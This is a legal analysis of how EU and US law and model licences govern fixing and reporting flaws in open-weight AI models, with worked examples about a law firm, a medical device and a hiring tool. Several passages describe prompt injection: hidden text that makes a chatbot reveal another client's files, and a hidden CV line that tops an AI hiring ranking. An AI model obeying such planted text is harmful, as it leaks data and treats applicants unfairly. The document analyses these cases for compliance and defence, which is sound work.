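The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act or CRA, covers software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. The company that markets a product under its own name is its manufacturer, so a vendor that sells a contract-review program with gpt-oss inside is the manufacturer of that program. The law firm CMS considers that it makes little legal difference here whether the vendor uses an open model or a commercial API.

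Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team within 24 hours. By the 72-hour mark it must follow up with more detail, and once a fix is available it has two weeks to submit its final report. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. If it doesn't, the response team may tell them. These duties cover older products too.

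The trigger is narrow because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration isn't enough. But the CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Hidden text that makes a vendor's chatbot reveal another client's files should qualify as a vulnerability, even if the flaw never gets a CVE identifier.

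Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to supply fixes starts on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They will also have to publish information about the flaws they fix and distribute updates securely. Ollama's silent fix of February 2026 and its updater that accepted unsigned files would be hard to defend under those rules. Ollama's software is free, but the company also sells a cloud service. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), free software can still count as commercial if its supplier uses it to make money from other services.

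A manufacturer may limit its fixes to the latest version of a product if users can get that version free and don't have to pay to adapt their hardware or software. If an AI vendor's new version contains a larger model that needs a second server, the vendor can't use this exception to stop fixing the old version.

Open-source projects that nobody monetises are mostly outside the CRA, but lighter rules apply to stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, is a likely example. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop, but it faces no fines. It has to inform users only when a severe incident affects the systems it provides for development. So a steward could report an exploited flaw in serving software to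 the authorities and still have no duty under the CRA to tell the law firm.

Hosting software on an open repository doesn't in itself make a hub a supplier, so Hugging Face probably has no duty to warn people who download a model there. The CRA doesn't cover in-house tools either. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that making a product for one's own use doesn't place it on the market.

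### Are bare weights software?

The CRA defines software as the part of a system made of "computer code". A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that computer code generally means either machine code, which a processor runs directly, or source code written in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that code reads, so a safetensors file published alone is probably not a software product.

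Even if the weights are not software, a regulator could reasonably decide that other files in the download are, such as the chat template and the Python files that come with some models.

For the CRA to apply, a free release must also be part of a commercial activity. OpenAI offers gpt-oss free under an open-source licence, which suggests that the CRA doesn't apply to it. A general hope of attracting customers to OpenAI's paid services seems a weak basis for calling a free download commercial, though someone could argue that it is enough. Kimi K3's restrictive licence makes it harder for Moonshot to rely on the open-source rules. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions.

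Once a vendor builds the weights into a product and sells it, the question matters much less, because the CRA makes the vendor responsible for the security of the whole product. That includes fixing behavioural flaws in the model. The vendor usually can't retrain the model, but it can add a filter, remove the product's access to sensitive files or switch models.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also become a manufacturer, with the same duties as the original one, if the change is a "substantial modification". This means that it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification, which seems too broad as a general rule, because an adapter that only teaches a model a house style may have neither effect. The modifier also has to supply the changed product to others commercially,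 so the insurance company that fine-tuned `base-8b` for its own staff isn't covered.

The EU's Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers another reason to provide updates. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm to individuals even if they were not negligent. The European Commission confirms that this liability covers defects caused by a missing update. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

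### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build with them. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to document each new model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and keep this information up to date.

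That last duty is the closest thing in the Act to a notice for deployers, but open-weight developers can often avoid it. The Act exempts models from the documentation duties if they have a free and open-source licence and their weights, structure and usage information are public. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* says the Commission's guidelines clarify these conditions. The exemption makes sense if the published information is accurate and current, but the template errors in gpt-oss show that it may not be.

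The most powerful models don't get the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. As with the CRA's rules for stewards, these reports go to officials and need not reach deployers. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and communication of risks to downstream users.

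Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model that are already in use.

Few people who modify a model take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose Examplelab trained `base-8b` on 15 trillion tokens and the insurance company fine-tuned it on 10 million. The computing power needed for training rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the company used less than a millionth of what Examplelab used.

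### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's strictest rules for deployers apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Systems that use open-weight models aren't exempt. If the provider, usually the company that developed the system, has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell its deployers. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national authority and suspend use.

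These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

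The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. AKOS says the ban applies from December 2, 2026. A provider can break it without intending such use if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards include correcting misuse that others report, and what is reasonable depends partly on the method of release, "such as open-source releases". This is a rare EU rule that considers corrections to an open release, but it doesn't explain what a provider should do about copies already downloaded.

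The ban doesn't force deployers to update. A design studio may keep using an old image generator for lawful work even if the generator lacks safeguards that its provider should have added.

### Voluntary standards

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are voluntary, although a customer can make them binding by contract. They cover open and proprietary models.

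The code asks developers to provide security updates where possible and to notify system operators (the organisations that deploy the model). Where an update isn't possible, developers need another plan for reducing the risk. They should treat a major update as a new version of the model, repeat the security tests, and help operators assess the change, for example by giving them early access. The advice on retesting seems right, given how unevenly safety improved across the Gemma generations.

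An organisation that adapts a model counts as a developer under the code, so the law firm would be both developer and operator once it trained an adapter. It would then be responsible for retesting after a major change. OpenAI has no way to notify the firm individually, but a public advisory would probably satisfy the code.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published voluntary guidance after a 2024 workshop with GitHub. The guidance, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, lists 15 measures, including channels for reporting incidents and policies for retiring models. It divides the work among model providers, companies that adapt models, hosting services and application developers, and warns that responsibility can fall between these groups. The law firm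 would count as an application developer because it built its own chatbot. A firm that bought one would be a user, and the division of work doesn't include users.

### Federal agencies and medical devices in the United States

The CISA deadlines for fixing security flaws bind US civilian federal agencies but barely address behavioural flaws. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum presumes that some uses, including hiring, are high-impact. An agency may therefore have to stop using a model that performs badly, even if the model has no security flaw with a CVE number. Neither the CISA deadlines nor the memorandum binds private firms.

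Changing the model in a medical device can trigger a regulatory review. Suppose a company sells approved, connected software that uses an open-weight model to flag urgent X-ray reports. US law requires the company to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, and to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials that includes open-source components. The company can usually install a security fix for llama.cpp without a new FDA review if the fix does nothing else. Replacing the model may require a new submission, because changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally do.

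The company can prepare for this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the company will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time. Retraining the same model on new reports would fit such a plan well, but switching to an unrelated model that was unknown when the company wrote the plan probably wouldn't. The company may therefore have good reason to keep a model with a modest flaw while it waits for permission to replace it, provided it can control the risk to patients.

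### Licences that ask for the latest version

A few licences require users to try to keep their model up to date. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) allow wide use of a model but forbid certain harmful uses. The version that came with BLOOM, a 2022 language model, and with early Stable Diffusion models includes the sentence "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." Google's original Gemma terms of February 2024 had a similar clause.

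The clause has since become less common. Google removed the duty from the Gemma terms within weeks, leaving only a statement that it may update Gemma. It released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Stability AI's revised RAIL licence for later Stable Diffusion models also seems to omit the duty. But a new licence for a new model doesn't normally change the terms of an old download, so someone who still runs an early Stable Diffusion model should read the licence that came with it.

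The clause would be hard to enforce. The licensor would have to find out which version a private company was running, then show that staying on the old version was unreasonable. The company could point to the cost of testing, the need for new hardware or worse results from the new version. A deployer that stayed on Gemma 2 because Gemma 3 was easier to manipulate would have a good argument. The meaning of "latest version" is also unclear when a publisher withdraws a model without a successor, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or when the next release is a different size.

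Even a licensor that proved a breach might gain little. It could end the licence, but copyright may not protect weights, and the licensor would struggle to show that someone else's old copy had cost it money. Enforcing the update clause is harder still for fine-tuned versions, because the RAIL licence specifically requires their publishers to pass on the restrictions on harmful use, but not the update clause.

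Özcan and colleagues think the limits in open-weight licences are often hard to enforce, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. Srikumar and colleagues have similar doubts about responsible-AI licences. Both are concerned with misuse, which may leave visible evidence, whereas a law firm that keeps an old model on its own server leaves almost none. The clause may still be useful inside an organisation, because a lawyer can cite it to get an old model reviewed.

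Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, under which OpenAI released gpt-oss, don't require users to update a model or developers to supply fixes. Apache 2.0 lets people use, modify and redistribute gpt-oss, and it disclaims any warranty.

### A flawed model in a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer in the Netherlands buys a program that ranks job applications. The vendor built it on a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss-20b, and it runs on the retailer's own server. A researcher finds that adding one line of hidden text to a CV moves the applicant to the top of the ranking. The retailer keeps using the program because the vendor has no replacement ready.

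| Who | Whom they must tell | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Nobody, though a voluntary report to the authorities is possible | – |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably nobody | – |
| Vendor | ENISA, the national response team and affected customers | Now, if a malicious actor has exploited the flaw |
| Vendor | Customers, and the national authority if people's rights are at risk | From December 2, 2027 |
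| Retailer | The data protection authority, within 72 hours | Now, if a breach of applicants' data puts them at risk |
| Retailer | The vendor and the national authority | From December 2, 2027, if use as instructed puts people's rights at risk |

The vendor's duty to report today depends on whether an applicant who hides text to get an interview is a "malicious actor", a term the CRA doesn't define. A cautious vendor would report, since the applicant is deliberately manipulating someone else's system. If only the researcher has tried the trick, the CRA doesn't yet require the vendor to tell the retailer.

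Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the data protection authority can already order the retailer to correct how it handles applicants' data or to stop handling it, for example if the ranking is unfair or insecure. Once the high-risk rules apply, the authority that supervises AI systems will be able to require the vendor or retailer to correct the program, or order its withdrawal. It would normally specify the result required rather than the model to use, so the vendor could comply by removing hidden text from CVs before the model reads them, if that worked.

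The start dates give vendors an incentive to leave a flawed model in place. The high-risk rules won't apply to a system already in use before December 2, 2027 until someone significantly changes its design, and replacing the model could count as such a change. The CRA has a similar cut-off for products sold before December 11, 2027, but it doesn't normally count an update as a substantial modification if the update only reduces a security risk. Adding a filter for hidden text therefore shouldn't count, but installing a new model that also interviews candidates probably would. The European Commission's staff originally gave an example in which such a change brought the whole product under the CRA, but Orrick reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidance doesn't require the manufacturer to bring the entire product into compliance.

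If the retailer had built the program itself, the CRA wouldn't apply, and no vendor would have to warn the retailer. Under the AI Act, the retailer would be both provider and deployer, so from December 2027 it might have to correct the program as well as suspend it, subject to the same exception for older systems. Until then, the data protection authority could still order the retailer to stop using the program.
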